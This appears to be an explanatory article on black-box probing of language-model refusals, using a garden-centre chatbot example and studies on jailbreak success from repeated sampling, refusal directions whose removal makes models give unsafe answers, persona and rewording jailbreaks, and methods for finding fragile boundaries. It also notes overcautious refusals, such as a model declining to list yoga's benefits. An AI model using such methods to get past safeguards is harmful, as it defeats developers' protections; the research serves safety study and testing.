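# Black-box prompt probing of language models: how attackers find fragile boundaries without seeing the internals

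## What can an attacker learn from a model's replies alone?

A language model is a program that continues text. The user's text is the *prompt*, and the continuation is the *reply*. In black-box prompt probing, a prober studies a model from outside by sending it a prompt, reading the reply, then altering the prompt and watching for a change in behaviour. Developers train public models to decline some requests, and a reply that does so is a *refusal*. A model may refuse a request in one wording but answer it in another that means the same, and anyone who finds such a gap can use it without knowing how the model works internally. Developers and independent testers also probe models, hoping to find these gaps first.

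Suppose a garden centre has a chat assistant on its website. The shop places a standing instruction, or *system prompt*, before every conversation, telling the model to discuss gardening and decline anything else. One customer asks, "When should I prune my apple tree?" and gets an answer. Another asks, "When is my old Bramley due for a haircut?" and is told that the assistant can help only with gardening. A Bramley is a variety of apple, so both customers asked the same thing. An outsider who sees both exchanges has reason to suspect that wording affects whether the assistant answers. She can't yet be sure, because the refusal may have been chance, and she doesn't know which part of the system produced it.

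### Why the same prompt gets a refusal once and an answer the next time

A model builds its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, a process called *sampling*. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, and higher values raise the chance of picking unlikely ones. The *seed* is the number that starts the random generator, so two runs with different seeds can diverge early. Each new token depends on those before it, so a reply that happens to open with an apology will probably continue as a refusal.

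A model may refuse a request in one run and answer it in another. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, running each request at four temperatures with five seeds, and had another model label every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests changed label at least once in the 20 runs. The average was 24.9 percent, which falls to 17.8 percent if partial answers count as answers and to 11.4 percent if they count as refusals. Even at temperature zero, 5 to 12 percent of requests changed label across seeds, probably because arithmetic on graphics processors is not exactly repeatable when many requests run together.

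Some of this is labelling noise, because the judge model sometimes gave different labels to identical replies. The four models are also small, at 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about the large commercial systems of 2026. Almost nine in ten copyright requests were unstable by Larsen's threshold, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Chance seems to matter most where the line between allowed and forbidden requests is already unclear.

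An attacker can exploit the randomness in a model's replies by repeating a request. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sent 100 harmful requests in plain form and counted a request as answered if any one of the tries succeeded. With Vicuna, an early open model, the share answered rose from 58 percent in five tries to 98 percent in 80. It rose from 7 to 11 percent with GPT-4o and from 5 to 9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, so repetition alone helped much less against the better-defended models. Even those small gains may be partly false, because a judge that occasionally errs is more likely to record a false success somewhere in 80 tries than in five. An *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, therefore means little without the number of tries. In the garden centre example, the outsider would likewise have to send both wordings several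 times and compare refusal rates before she could conclude that the haircut made the difference.

### What each level of access reveals

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside testers by how much access they have to a model. With black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access covers everything, including the right to retrain the model. The scheme follows *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which took it from software testing.

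The middle term, "grey-box", has more than one meaning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "gray-box" for an attacker with partial *knowledge*, such as one who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. For prompt probing, it is more useful to define grey-box access narrowly, as black-box access plus some numerical output, such as token probabilities or a classifier's scores. An ordinary customer might plausibly get this access, because some interfaces return such numbers with the text.

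Suppose the garden centre's assistant uses a topic filter to score each question from 0 to 1 for how much it looks like gardening, and refuses any question that scores below 0.5. The three levels then look like this.

- **Black-box:** the prober sees that the assistant answers the pruning question and refuses the haircut question. If she tries "When should I cut back my Bramley?" and gets an answer, that wording looks exactly as safe as the first.
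- **Grey-box:** she sees scores of 0.97, 0.41 and 0.58. The third wording only just passed, and she knows it before anything has flipped.
- **White-box:** she can read and change the model's *weights*, the numbers that training has set, and its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. She can also compute *gradients*, which give the change in the score for a small change in each part of the input's numerical form. She can look for the words that pull the score down without trying rewordings one by one, and she can examine the *hidden states*, the lists of numbers by which the model represents its input.

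NIST calls attacks that use a model's numerical scores *score-based* and attacks that use only its final decision *decision-based*. An attacker can use scores to see whether a failed attempt came closer, which a bare refusal doesn't reveal. Charnock and colleagues warn that an outsider can also use token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. NIST accordingly lists withholding the probabilities as one defence.

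A chatbot's reply contains more than a label. It may answer part of the question, or decline and give a reason. But the reason is generated text, and an attacker with only black-box access can't check whether it had anything to do with the decision to decline.

### Several safeguards behind one refusal

An attacker who appears to be querying a single model is usually facing several safeguards. The model's own safety training teaches it to refuse. *Guard models* are separate classifiers that label prompts or replies safe or unsafe. The operator also watches accounts over time and can restrict or ban them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written just before the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes this arrangement of trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline abuse detection. Some of OpenAI's classifiers work on the model's activations. Luo and Han divide the pipeline into six stages,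 including one that rewrites the user's prompt before the model receives it and another that revises the finished reply.

Guard models can have layers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents a guard for Anthropic's Claude models, a lightweight first check scores every exchange and passes about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a larger classifier. The system refuses 0.05 percent of production traffic and adds 3.5 percent to the computation required. These are the developer's own measurements. The refusal figure excludes refusals by the model itself but includes both justified and mistaken refusals by the guard, so the guard mistakenly blocks at most that share of traffic.

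In the case of the refused haircut, the model may have followed its system prompt too literally, a filter on the input may have stopped the question before the model received it, or a filter on the output may have discarded a good paragraph on pruning. Each cause needs a different repair, but the customer cannot tell them apart if the shop shows the same polite sentence every time. An attacker has the same problem. If a rewording gets past an input filter but the model's training still leads it to refuse, the attacker sees only another refusal.

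Account monitoring also makes replies harder to interpret, because the safeguards may depend on who is asking. OpenAI refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it judges to be higher risk, so two people can send the same prompt and get different decisions because of their accounts. If a prober's traffic starts to look suspicious, her own probing could trigger stricter safeguards and change the results she is trying to measure.

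A system's responses sometimes reveal its safeguards. When the monitor that watches Astra for unauthorised actions pauses a task, OpenAI may ask a user of ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex to review the action. In the API, the task stops. Testers who work with the developer can learn much more. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluators who query the system with its classifiers switched off, or a version of the model without refusals. These evaluators still only send and read text, but by comparing configurations they can tell which safeguard blocked a request. They also learn what the model can do, which a deployed system's guardrails may hide.

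### Decision boundaries and the two ways to get them wrong

A system that answers some prompts and refuses others divides the space of possible prompts into two regions. The *decision boundary* is the set of prompts at which the system switches from one decision to the other. Because replies are sampled, the switch is gradual. If *p* is the probability that the system refuses a given prompt, then *p* is close to 0 well inside the answered region and close to 1 well inside the refused one. For prompts in between, repeated tries give mixed results, and the natural place to draw the boundary is where *p* passes one half.

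A model can reasonably have boundaries, since requests that differ in meaning often deserve different treatment. The problem is a *fragile boundary*, which a request can cross through a change in form alone, with its meaning intact. If repeated tries confirm the first impression, the haircut question has crossed one.

A system can make two errors at a boundary. It can refuse a harmless request, as happened to the Bramley's owner, which is called a *false refusal*. It can also answer a request it should refuse, which in safety work means a harmful one. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that deliberately causes this second error by making the system's safeguards fail. NIST defines the word by intent, as a direct prompting attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output, so a failed attempt would also count.

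A fourth customer of the garden centre shows why it is hard to reduce both errors at once. She asks what tyre pressure is right for the van she uses to carry her compost and seedlings. The question is about a van, but it contains garden words, and the topic filter gives it a score of 0.62.

| Question | About gardening? | Score | Refuse below 0.4 | Refuse below 0.5 | Refuse below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
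| Prune my apple tree | Yes | 0.97 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| Tyre pressure for the compost van | No | 0.62 | Answer (error) | Answer (error) | Refuse |
| Cut back my Bramley | Yes | 0.58 | Answer | Answer | Refuse (error) |
| Haircut for my Bramley | Yes | 0.41 | Answer | Refuse (error) | Refuse (error) |

No threshold sorts all four questions correctly, because the van question scores higher than two real gardening questions. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, the shop needs a filter whose scores depend more on a question's meaning than on its vocabulary.

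A model can err by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones, and the rate of one error is hard to interpret without the other. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that refused everything would score 100 percent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims both safer handling of unsafe requests and fewer unnecessary refusals, but gives no separate numbers for the two. Luo and Han point to two public test sets for unnecessary refusals, XSTest and OR-Bench, which contain harmless prompts that lie close to the safety boundary.

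### Earlier history: spam filters and image classifiers

Attacks that use only a classifier's decisions, called label-only attacks, are older than chatbots. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek in 2005, worked out how to evade the linear classifiers in spam filters. Such a filter adds up a weight for each word, so enough words typical of legitimate mail can outweigh the ones typical of spam. For years, label-only attacks worked only on simple classifiers like these.

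*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) extended them to deep networks that recognise images. The attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, which can be pure noise, and tries to turn it into a near copy of an original photograph while keeping it misclassified. Each round takes a random step at a constant distance from the original, then a small step towards it. The attack keeps a move only if the label is still wrong, so it follows the decision boundary. It needs no scores or gradients. On three well-known image networks, it found smaller distortions than one of the leading gradient-based attacks of the time, but larger ones than another. It also worked on two commercial recognition services.

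Such attacks take many queries, and later work tried to reduce the number. According to NIST, recent methods for evading classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) assumes that operators of real security systems may log queries and slow down or cut off a suspicious user, which makes a low count more important.

An attacker can probe a language model in the same black-box setting as an image model, but she can't change or measure the input as finely. She can change a pixel by as little as she likes and measure the change exactly, whereas a sentence changes by whole words or characters. She also has no exact way to measure how far "prune my apple tree" is from "a haircut for my Bramley", or to tell whether the meaning has been preserved.

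## How are harmfulness and refusal encoded inside a model?

A black-box prober cannot measure exactly how far apart two sentences are in meaning. A researcher with white-box access can measure the hidden states that a language model computes from each text before it replies. Researchers have compared these states across many prompts and found that some models represent the harmfulness of a request in some places and the coming refusal in others. The two signals do not always match, which may be one reason boundaries are fragile.

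### Hidden states

Most language models are *transformers*, stacks of layers that process every token of the input. Each token begins as a list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and each layer adds two updates to the list:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + MLP update

The *attention* update carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) update uses a small network inside each layer to transform the information already at that token. Attention cannot draw on later tokens, so within a question, only the hidden state at the last word can reflect the whole question.

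Chat software also places the request in a *template*, which adds tokens that the user never sees. The template ends with a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn stops and the model's begins. Researchers therefore have two natural places to look for a decision: the last token of the request and the last token of the template, just before the reply starts.

### From two groups of prompts to a direction

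To find a concept direction, researchers usually start with two groups of prompts that differ in the concept. They run the model on every prompt, record the hidden state at the same layer and position each time, and subtract one average from the other, a method called *difference in means*:

direction = mean hidden state over harmful prompts − mean hidden state over harmless prompts

A new prompt's score is its *projection* onto this direction, which measures how far its hidden state extends that way:

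score = (hidden state · direction) ÷ length of direction

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Many studies also divide by the length of the hidden state, which gives the *cosine similarity*, a number between −1 and 1. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose the garden centre's assistant had hidden states of only two numbers, and that gardening questions averaged (5, 2) while other questions averaged (1, 2). The direction is the difference between them, (4, 0). A rambling question about parking, with the hidden state (1, 9), scores 1, the same as the average for questions that aren't about gardening. If the researcher had collected her gardening questions from chatty customers, their average might have been (5, 5) instead. The direction would then be (4, 3), and the parking question would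 score 6.2, close to the new gardening average of 7, because the direction would measure chattiness as well as gardening. Subtracting one average from the other removes only what the two groups have in common, so the direction reflects every average difference between the chosen prompts.

### One refusal direction, then several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. All were *open-weight*, meaning that their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware has white-box access. For each model, the researchers compared 128 harmful prompts with 128 harmless ones at every layer and every template token after the request, which produced many candidate directions. They tested these by intervening on the model and chose the one that most affected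 refusal while changing other behaviour least.

They then ran two tests on fresh requests. In the first, they removed the direction by subtracting each hidden state's component along it, at every layer and token. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests now refused far fewer and produced unsafe text. In the second, they added the direction at one layer while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga can be dangerous. These results show that refusal depends on the direction and that adding it can be enough to cause refusal.

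The results varied more when Arditi and colleagues made the removal permanent by editing the weights. Without a system prompt, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 percent of the requests in a public test set, with one answer per request. This fell to 22.6 percent with the model's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The edited Qwen 7B showed no such gap. Something other than the removed direction was evidently still helping Llama 2 refuse.

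Later work found more than one direction for refusal. According to the multilingual safety study *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that refusal depends on cones of directions, any of which can produce or suppress it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding any of them to the hidden states led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The study attributed this to a core of features shared by all the categories, with category-specific features shaping the style of the refusal.

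Whether a cosine of 0.5 is high depends on what chance would produce. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that hidden states near the end of the template vary in only about 8 to 15 independent ways in all four models tested. Chance alone can therefore produce cosines of 0.4 to 0.5 between directions taken there, although unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions should have a cosine near zero. The effects of adding and removing directions are thus better evidence than the angles between them, and they suggest that refusal has a common mechanism that can be triggered in several ways.

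### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Arditi and colleagues built their direction from harmful prompts that the models refused and harmless prompts that they answered. Harmfulness and refusal therefore coincided in their data, so the direction could have represented either. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by examining harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

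The experiments used three open models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At each layer, they compared the hidden states of the model's mistakes (harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused) with two averages, one for refused harmful requests and one for answered harmless requests. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered still resembled other harmful requests, but at the last token of the template they resembled requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and refused requests at the second. The hidden state therefore seems to reflect mainly harmfulness at the end of the request and mainly whether the model will refuse at the end of the template.

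Leaving out the template tokens that follow the request reduced the refusal rate for plain harmful requests from 96 to 58.9 percent on Llama 3, with smaller drops on the other two models. The models apparently need those tokens to turn a sign of harm into a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues then extracted a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. By itself, this is weak evidence that the directions represent different things, because directions taken at different tokens might differ anyway. We also can't distinguish them by whether the model refuses, since adding either direction can cause refusals. On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94 percent of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. The harmfulness direction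 had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

The researchers needed a task in which harmfulness and refusal would push the reply in opposite directions. They took a request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and asked the model whether it could cause harm. The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Without intervention, it answered "No" for harmless requests.

- **Adding the harmfulness direction** flipped the answer to "Certainly", as though the request had become harmful.
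- **Adding the refusal direction** generally left the answer at "No", even though the same change makes a model refuse an ordinary request.

For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Zhao and colleagues saw similar results on the other models and with other wordings of the question.

This is the best evidence for the separation, because the same kind of intervention had opposite effects. It doesn't establish what the refusal direction represents. "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal, so the direction may simply make such words more likely. Zhao and colleagues lean towards this reading and describe the direction as encoding surface-level signals of refusal.

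Training may explain the split. Developers first train a *base model* to continue text, then train it further to hold conversations and decline some requests. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) used an *activation probe*, a small classifier trained on hidden states, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probe already worked on base models, while the chat versions pushed more strongly towards refusal, mainly through their MLP updates. Reblitz-Richardson studied OLMo-3, a model whose developer publishes versions from throughout training. The base model already represented moral content in nearly its final form, but its nearest equivalent of a refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the finished model's refusal direction.

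Reblitz-Richardson also tested which part of that moral content affects refusal. He swapped progressively larger parts of it between the hidden states of 42 matched pairs of requests. In OLMo-3, moral judgments changed more as he swapped more, but the effect on refusal levelled off after a single harm direction. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore depends on a small part of what the model represents about a request. But refusal in Llama 3.1 8B seemed to depend on moral content more broadly, so the finding may not hold for other models.

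### A toy boundary that form alone can cross

If refusal depends on a harm signal plus other things, a change in the other things can flip the decision. Take a made-up system that refuses whenever this score is above zero:

score = harm + 0.6 × command form − 1.2

Here *harm* is the system's internal estimate of how harmful the request is, and *command form* is 1 if the user phrases the request as a command and 0 otherwise.

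| Version of the request | Harm | Command form | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrased as a command | 0.9 | 1 | +0.3 | Refuse |
| Same request, phrased another way | 0.9 | 0 | −0.3 | Answer |
| Command that hides the harm | 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 | Answer |

The first two rows have the same harm estimate, 0.9, but different decisions. The boundary is at a harm of 0.6 for commands and 1.2 for everything else, so every request between those values is fragile. The width of this band equals the weight on command form, so the developer would have to lower that weight to shrink it. Changing the constant of 1.2 would only move the band.

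Harmless requests can also fall in the band. "Tell me how to kill the lights in my bedroom" might get a harm estimate of 0.7 because of the word "kill". As a command, it scores +0.1, and the system refuses. The question "Which switch kills the lights in my bedroom?" has the same harm estimate but scores −0.5, and the system answers.

The last two rows of the table look identical from outside because both end in an answer, and they even have the same score. In one, the system still detects the harm but doesn't refuse, and in the other it no longer detects the harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish these failures in real models either, although they need different repairs. The first needs a better link between detecting harm and refusing, and the second needs more or better safety data. The weight of 0.6 is invented, and in a real model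 something other than the grammar of a request might play the role that grammar plays here.

### Three families of attack, three patterns

Evidence from real jailbreaks suggests that both failures occur. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive prompts sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal. Prompts with adversarial templates or meaningless added text tended to weaken the refusal signal, and sometimes the harmfulness signal stayed high.

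Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked at this more closely in two newer open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They built a harm direction and a refusal direction from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then projected three families of jailbreak onto them: prompts that give the model a persona, prompts that reword the request, and prompts that disguise it as computer code. They also built separate harm and refusal directions for the reply by averaging hidden states over its first 32 tokens. The patterns below are from a late layer of Llama, where the two prompt directions were nearly at right angles.

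| Type of prompt | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |
| Persona | High | Suppressed | High |
| Rewording | Below zero | Active | High |
| Code | Near harmless prompts | Near harmless prompts | Moderate |

Persona prompts resemble the second row of the toy table, where the harm signal is present but the refusal signal is missing. Code prompts resemble the third row, except that both signals are missing. More surprisingly, the last column shows that with persona and reworded prompts, the model's hidden states had strong signs of harm and even of refusal while it was writing the harmful reply, but it kept writing. Chua and colleagues suggest that these signals arrive too late, after the prompt has committed the model to answering.

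The reworded prompts fit that account less well. Their refusal signal was active before the reply began, early enough for the model to refuse, but it answered anyway. A high reading on the refusal direction evidently isn't always enough to produce a refusal. The comparison also included only successful jailbreak prompts. Without failed attempts from the same families, it is impossible to tell whether a pattern makes an attack work or is just a feature of that style of writing.

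The patterns also varied by model. On Qwen, persona and reworded prompts had moderate to high readings on both directions, and only the code prompts looked clearly different from plain harmful requests. Across five model families, the harm and refusal directions were consistently distinct during the reply, but their separation before the reply varied and was cleanest on Llama and Gemma. The account of Qwen is not entirely consistent. Chua and colleagues report low cosines between the two directions (0.05 to 0.17) through most of its layers, but also list it among the models with more entangled directions. Even on Llama, the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and separated only in later layers.

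*HARC* is named after a training method that ties the harm and refusal directions together, so that either signal should trigger a refusal. The method partly tests the analysis, because it should help least against code prompts if they produce almost no harm signal. On Llama, in a single training run, it cut the success rate of code attacks only from 35 to 29 percent, but cut that of reworded prompts from 47 to 6 percent. However, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data cut the success rate of reworded prompts to 4.7 percent and also failed against code, so the result is little evidence about the directions in particular. Tying the directions together did seem to improve false refusals, which were 3.5 percent on the XSTest prompts, compared with 23.9 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

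### Predicting success before the reply begins

If signals at the end of a prompt help determine the outcome, it should be possible to predict that outcome before the model starts writing. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They use *operational state* to mean the condition that earlier text puts a model in. They kept the harmful requests and the attacks fixed and changed only the system prompt, using either the default setup or one of five short personality descriptions unrelated to safety.

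The tests covered seven open models and three attacks. In 18 of the 21 combinations, at least one of the personality descriptions raised the attack success rate. The largest rise was on Llama 2 7B, from 2 to 58 percent, counting one reply per request at temperature zero. In another case the rate fell from 54 to 2 percent. The same description could raise the rate for one model and lower it for another, so no personality was safer in general. Without an attack, the harmful requests failed every time under every description.

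Park and colleagues examined the internals of one model, Llama 2 13B, under one attack. They ran 50 requests under each of the six system prompts, which gave 300 examples, and recorded the hidden state at the last input token. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each number in the hidden state a weight, to separate attacks that succeeded from those that failed. The weights define an axis similar to a concept direction, but fitted to attack outcomes rather than calculated as the difference between two averages.

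The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976, depending on the layer. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. System prompts with higher attack success rates also had higher average scores, with a correlation of 0.94.

These figures probably overstate how well the classifier would do on new requests. Park and colleagues tested it on held-out examples, splitting the data so that each part had a similar share of successes, but they do not describe keeping all six versions of a request in the same part. If those versions were spread across parts, the classifier could have learnt in training that a particular request tends to succeed, and then been tested on the same request under another system prompt. Such memorising would be easy, because their success rates imply only about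 56 successes among the 300 examples, and each hidden state contains far more numbers than that. The AUROC was already 0.971 at layer 4, when the model had done little of its processing, which may be a sign of memorising.

The correlation of 0.94 is also weaker evidence than it seems. It rests on at most six points, one for each system prompt. Success rates ranged from 6 to 38 percent across those prompts, so a classifier could lower its errors just by identifying the system prompt and scoring examples by that prompt's success rate. That would produce a strong correlation even if the axis had nothing to do with refusal.

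Two further checks are more reassuring. A classifier trained on the personality descriptions still reached 0.890 on 15 ordinary role descriptions that people had shared online, though the correlation dropped to 0.61. On the smaller Llama 2 7B, a classifier trained the same way as the original reached 0.908. But the test with new roles used the same 50 requests. Holding out whole requests would show how much of the accuracy carries over to new ones. Park and colleagues do not claim that the axis causes anything, and they did not try adding or removing it.

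### When a readable signal isn't the one the model uses

A probe can find information that plays no part in the model's decision to refuse. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) gives an example from Falcon-Mamba, a language model without attention. A linear probe on a single internal component distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.95. The prompts were matched in surface wording, and a probe that used only the wording scored 0.54, close to guessing. But the component only reflected the harm signal, and another part of the model controlled refusal.

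Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the models began to comply, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. The refusal signal hardly changed either, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that it controls refusal. Perhaps the fine-tuning altered how later parts of the model use the refusal signal. A monitor that tracked only that signal would have wrongly predicted that the models would refuse.

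Interventions are better evidence than probes, but they also need controls. A large change to a model's activations in any direction can disrupt the model, which may then stop refusing for reasons unrelated to refusal. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, compared its refusal direction with random directions of the same size. If random directions have the same effect, the effect isn't specific to the refusal direction.

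Probes need similar controls, because they can easily look better than they are. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, which studied requests in encoded text, originally included an internal probe but then withdrew most of the conclusions drawn from it. A standard statistical test suggested that the probe worked on 14 encodings, but only two remained after a stricter comparison with text that the model could not possibly decode.

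The choice of prompts is another source of uncertainty. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, whereas *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compared prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered. Some harmful prompts fall in the answered group in the second comparison, so its "refusal direction" may not match the first. The researchers also read the signal at the last token of the prompt on Qwen3 8B but at the fifth from last on Llama 3.1 8B. And if the harmful prompts in a study include more commands than the harmless ones, its harm direction will partly measure command form, just as the garden centre's direction came to measure chattiness. A researcher using that direction could then mistake a change in grammar for a change in harm.

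All of these experiments used open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters and none above 72 billion. The commercial systems of 2026 are harder to study because outsiders can't normally read their hidden states, and because a refusal may come from a separate guard model. Their models probably also represent harm and refusal separately, since this split has appeared in several families of open models. The details are much less certain, because even Llama and Qwen models of similar size responded differently to the same attacks. A pattern found in one of them is therefore a poor guide to what a rewording does inside a closed model.

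## How is a boundary located when the only signal is a refusal or an answer?

An outsider can learn how a closed model handles a rewording only by testing that model directly. A single refusal or answer reveals little, but she can locate a boundary by keeping the meaning of a request fixed, changing one feature of its form, sending each version many times and comparing the refusal rates.

### Comparing two wordings

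Suppose the garden centre's assistant has no topic filter and relies on the model to follow its system prompt. A tester asks "When is my old Bramley due for a haircut?" 20 times, and the assistant refuses 19 times. She then changes "haircut" to "trim" and asks another 20 times, and the assistant refuses 11 times.

Twenty tries give only an estimate of the true refusal rate. A 95 percent confidence interval shows the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. The *Wilson interval* suits small samples:

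interval = [r + z²/2n ± z √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *r* is the observed refusal rate, *n* is the number of tries, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The simpler textbook formula, r ± z √(r(1 − r)/n), would give the haircut question an upper limit of 1.05, which is impossible for a rate.

| Wording | Refusals | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "due for a haircut" | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.76 to 0.99 |
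| "due for a trim" | 11 of 20 | 0.55 | 0.34 to 0.74 |

The intervals don't overlap, so the word probably matters. If it made no difference, a gap this large would turn up in fewer than one in 100 such experiments. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the true gap could be anywhere from about 13 to 61 percentage points. With only five tries per wording, the tester might have seen five refusals for one and three for the other. The intervals for those refusal rates run from 0.57 to 1 and from 0.23 to 0.88, which overlap too much to show whether the word matters.

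She also doesn't know which side of the boundary the second wording is on, because the interval for its refusal rate includes one half. Wordings close to the boundary are the ones a prober most wants to measure, but they take the most tries. If the second wording's true refusal rate is 0.55, she would need roughly 380 tries to show that the assistant refuses it more often than not.

To test whether slang in general affects refusals, the tester needs many pairs of prompts, each with a plain and a slang version of the same question. A single pair supports a conclusion only about its own words, here "haircut" and "trim". Suppose she writes 30 pairs and the assistant's usual decision differs within ten of them. In nine it refuses only the slang version, and in one it refuses only the plain version. If slang had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time. Pairing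 helps because a model refuses some questions more readily than others however they are worded, and comparing two versions of the same question controls for that difference.

The tester should start a new conversation for every try and shuffle the order of the wordings. If she sent all the plain questions on Monday and all the slang versions on Tuesday, an overnight update to the assistant could look like an effect of slang.

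### Checking the meaning and the judge

A comparison of refusal rates shows a fragile boundary only if both prompts ask for the same thing. "When can I cut down my Bramley?" is worded much like the original, but the person asking may want to fell the tree. Testers can check for this by showing each pair to readers who don't know the results and asking whether a single answer would satisfy both people. They can include some pairs that do differ, to see whether the readers notice. This check matters even more for harmful requests, because a version that asks for less detail may deserve a different decision.

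She also needs a reliable way to label the replies. She can read 40 replies about apple trees herself, but large studies use an automated judge, usually another language model. A simpler judge searches for stock refusal phrases and counts every other reply as an answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on replies from three open models to 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded in 96 percent of cases according to the phrase search, but in only 2.7 percent according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each reply was. The researchers read 50 of the replies, all from Vicuna, and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

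A judge doesn't have to be perfect if the tester knows how often it errs. For a judge that looks for harmful answers, the rate it reports is

reported rate = (t × true rate) + f × (1 − true rate)

where *t* is the share of harmful replies that it correctly marks as harmful, and *f* is the share of safe replies that it wrongly marks as harmful. The tester can estimate both from replies that people have also labelled, then solve for the true rate:

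true rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (t − f)

*SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, reports its judge's accuracy. The judge marked 183 of 186 harmful replies as harmful, so *t* is 0.984, but it also marked 43 of 314 safe replies as harmful, so *f* is 0.137. If the success rate measured with this judge were 20 percent, the corrected rate would be about 7 percent. A system that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on almost 14 percent of requests with this judge.

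*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with a confidence interval. But *t* and *f* can change with the system under test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical systems that both give harmful answers half the time. A judge that is 80 percent accurate on each could still report rates of 46 and 60 percent, because it makes different kinds of error on the two. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one set of error rates for several models without evidence that the rates are the same for all of them.

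Attacks can change a judge's error rates too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on replies from various attacks. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. That probably overstates the problem for ordinary use, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already called harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. But the replies they did label are the kind that determine a reported success rate. A tester who only needs to know whether a gardening assistant refused has a much easier labelling task.

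### Finding the switch in a graded series

A tester may also want to know where between two topics the assistant starts refusing. Suppose she writes 16 requests about basil and orders them from growing it to cooking with it. She already knows that the assistant answers the first, which asks how to sow the seeds, and refuses the last, which asks how long to simmer the leaves in a tomato sauce. If the assistant refuses every request after the first one it refuses, it switches from answering to refusing only once, in one of the 15 gaps between requests. She can find the switch by *bisection*, which means testing a request near the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the switch, and repeating.

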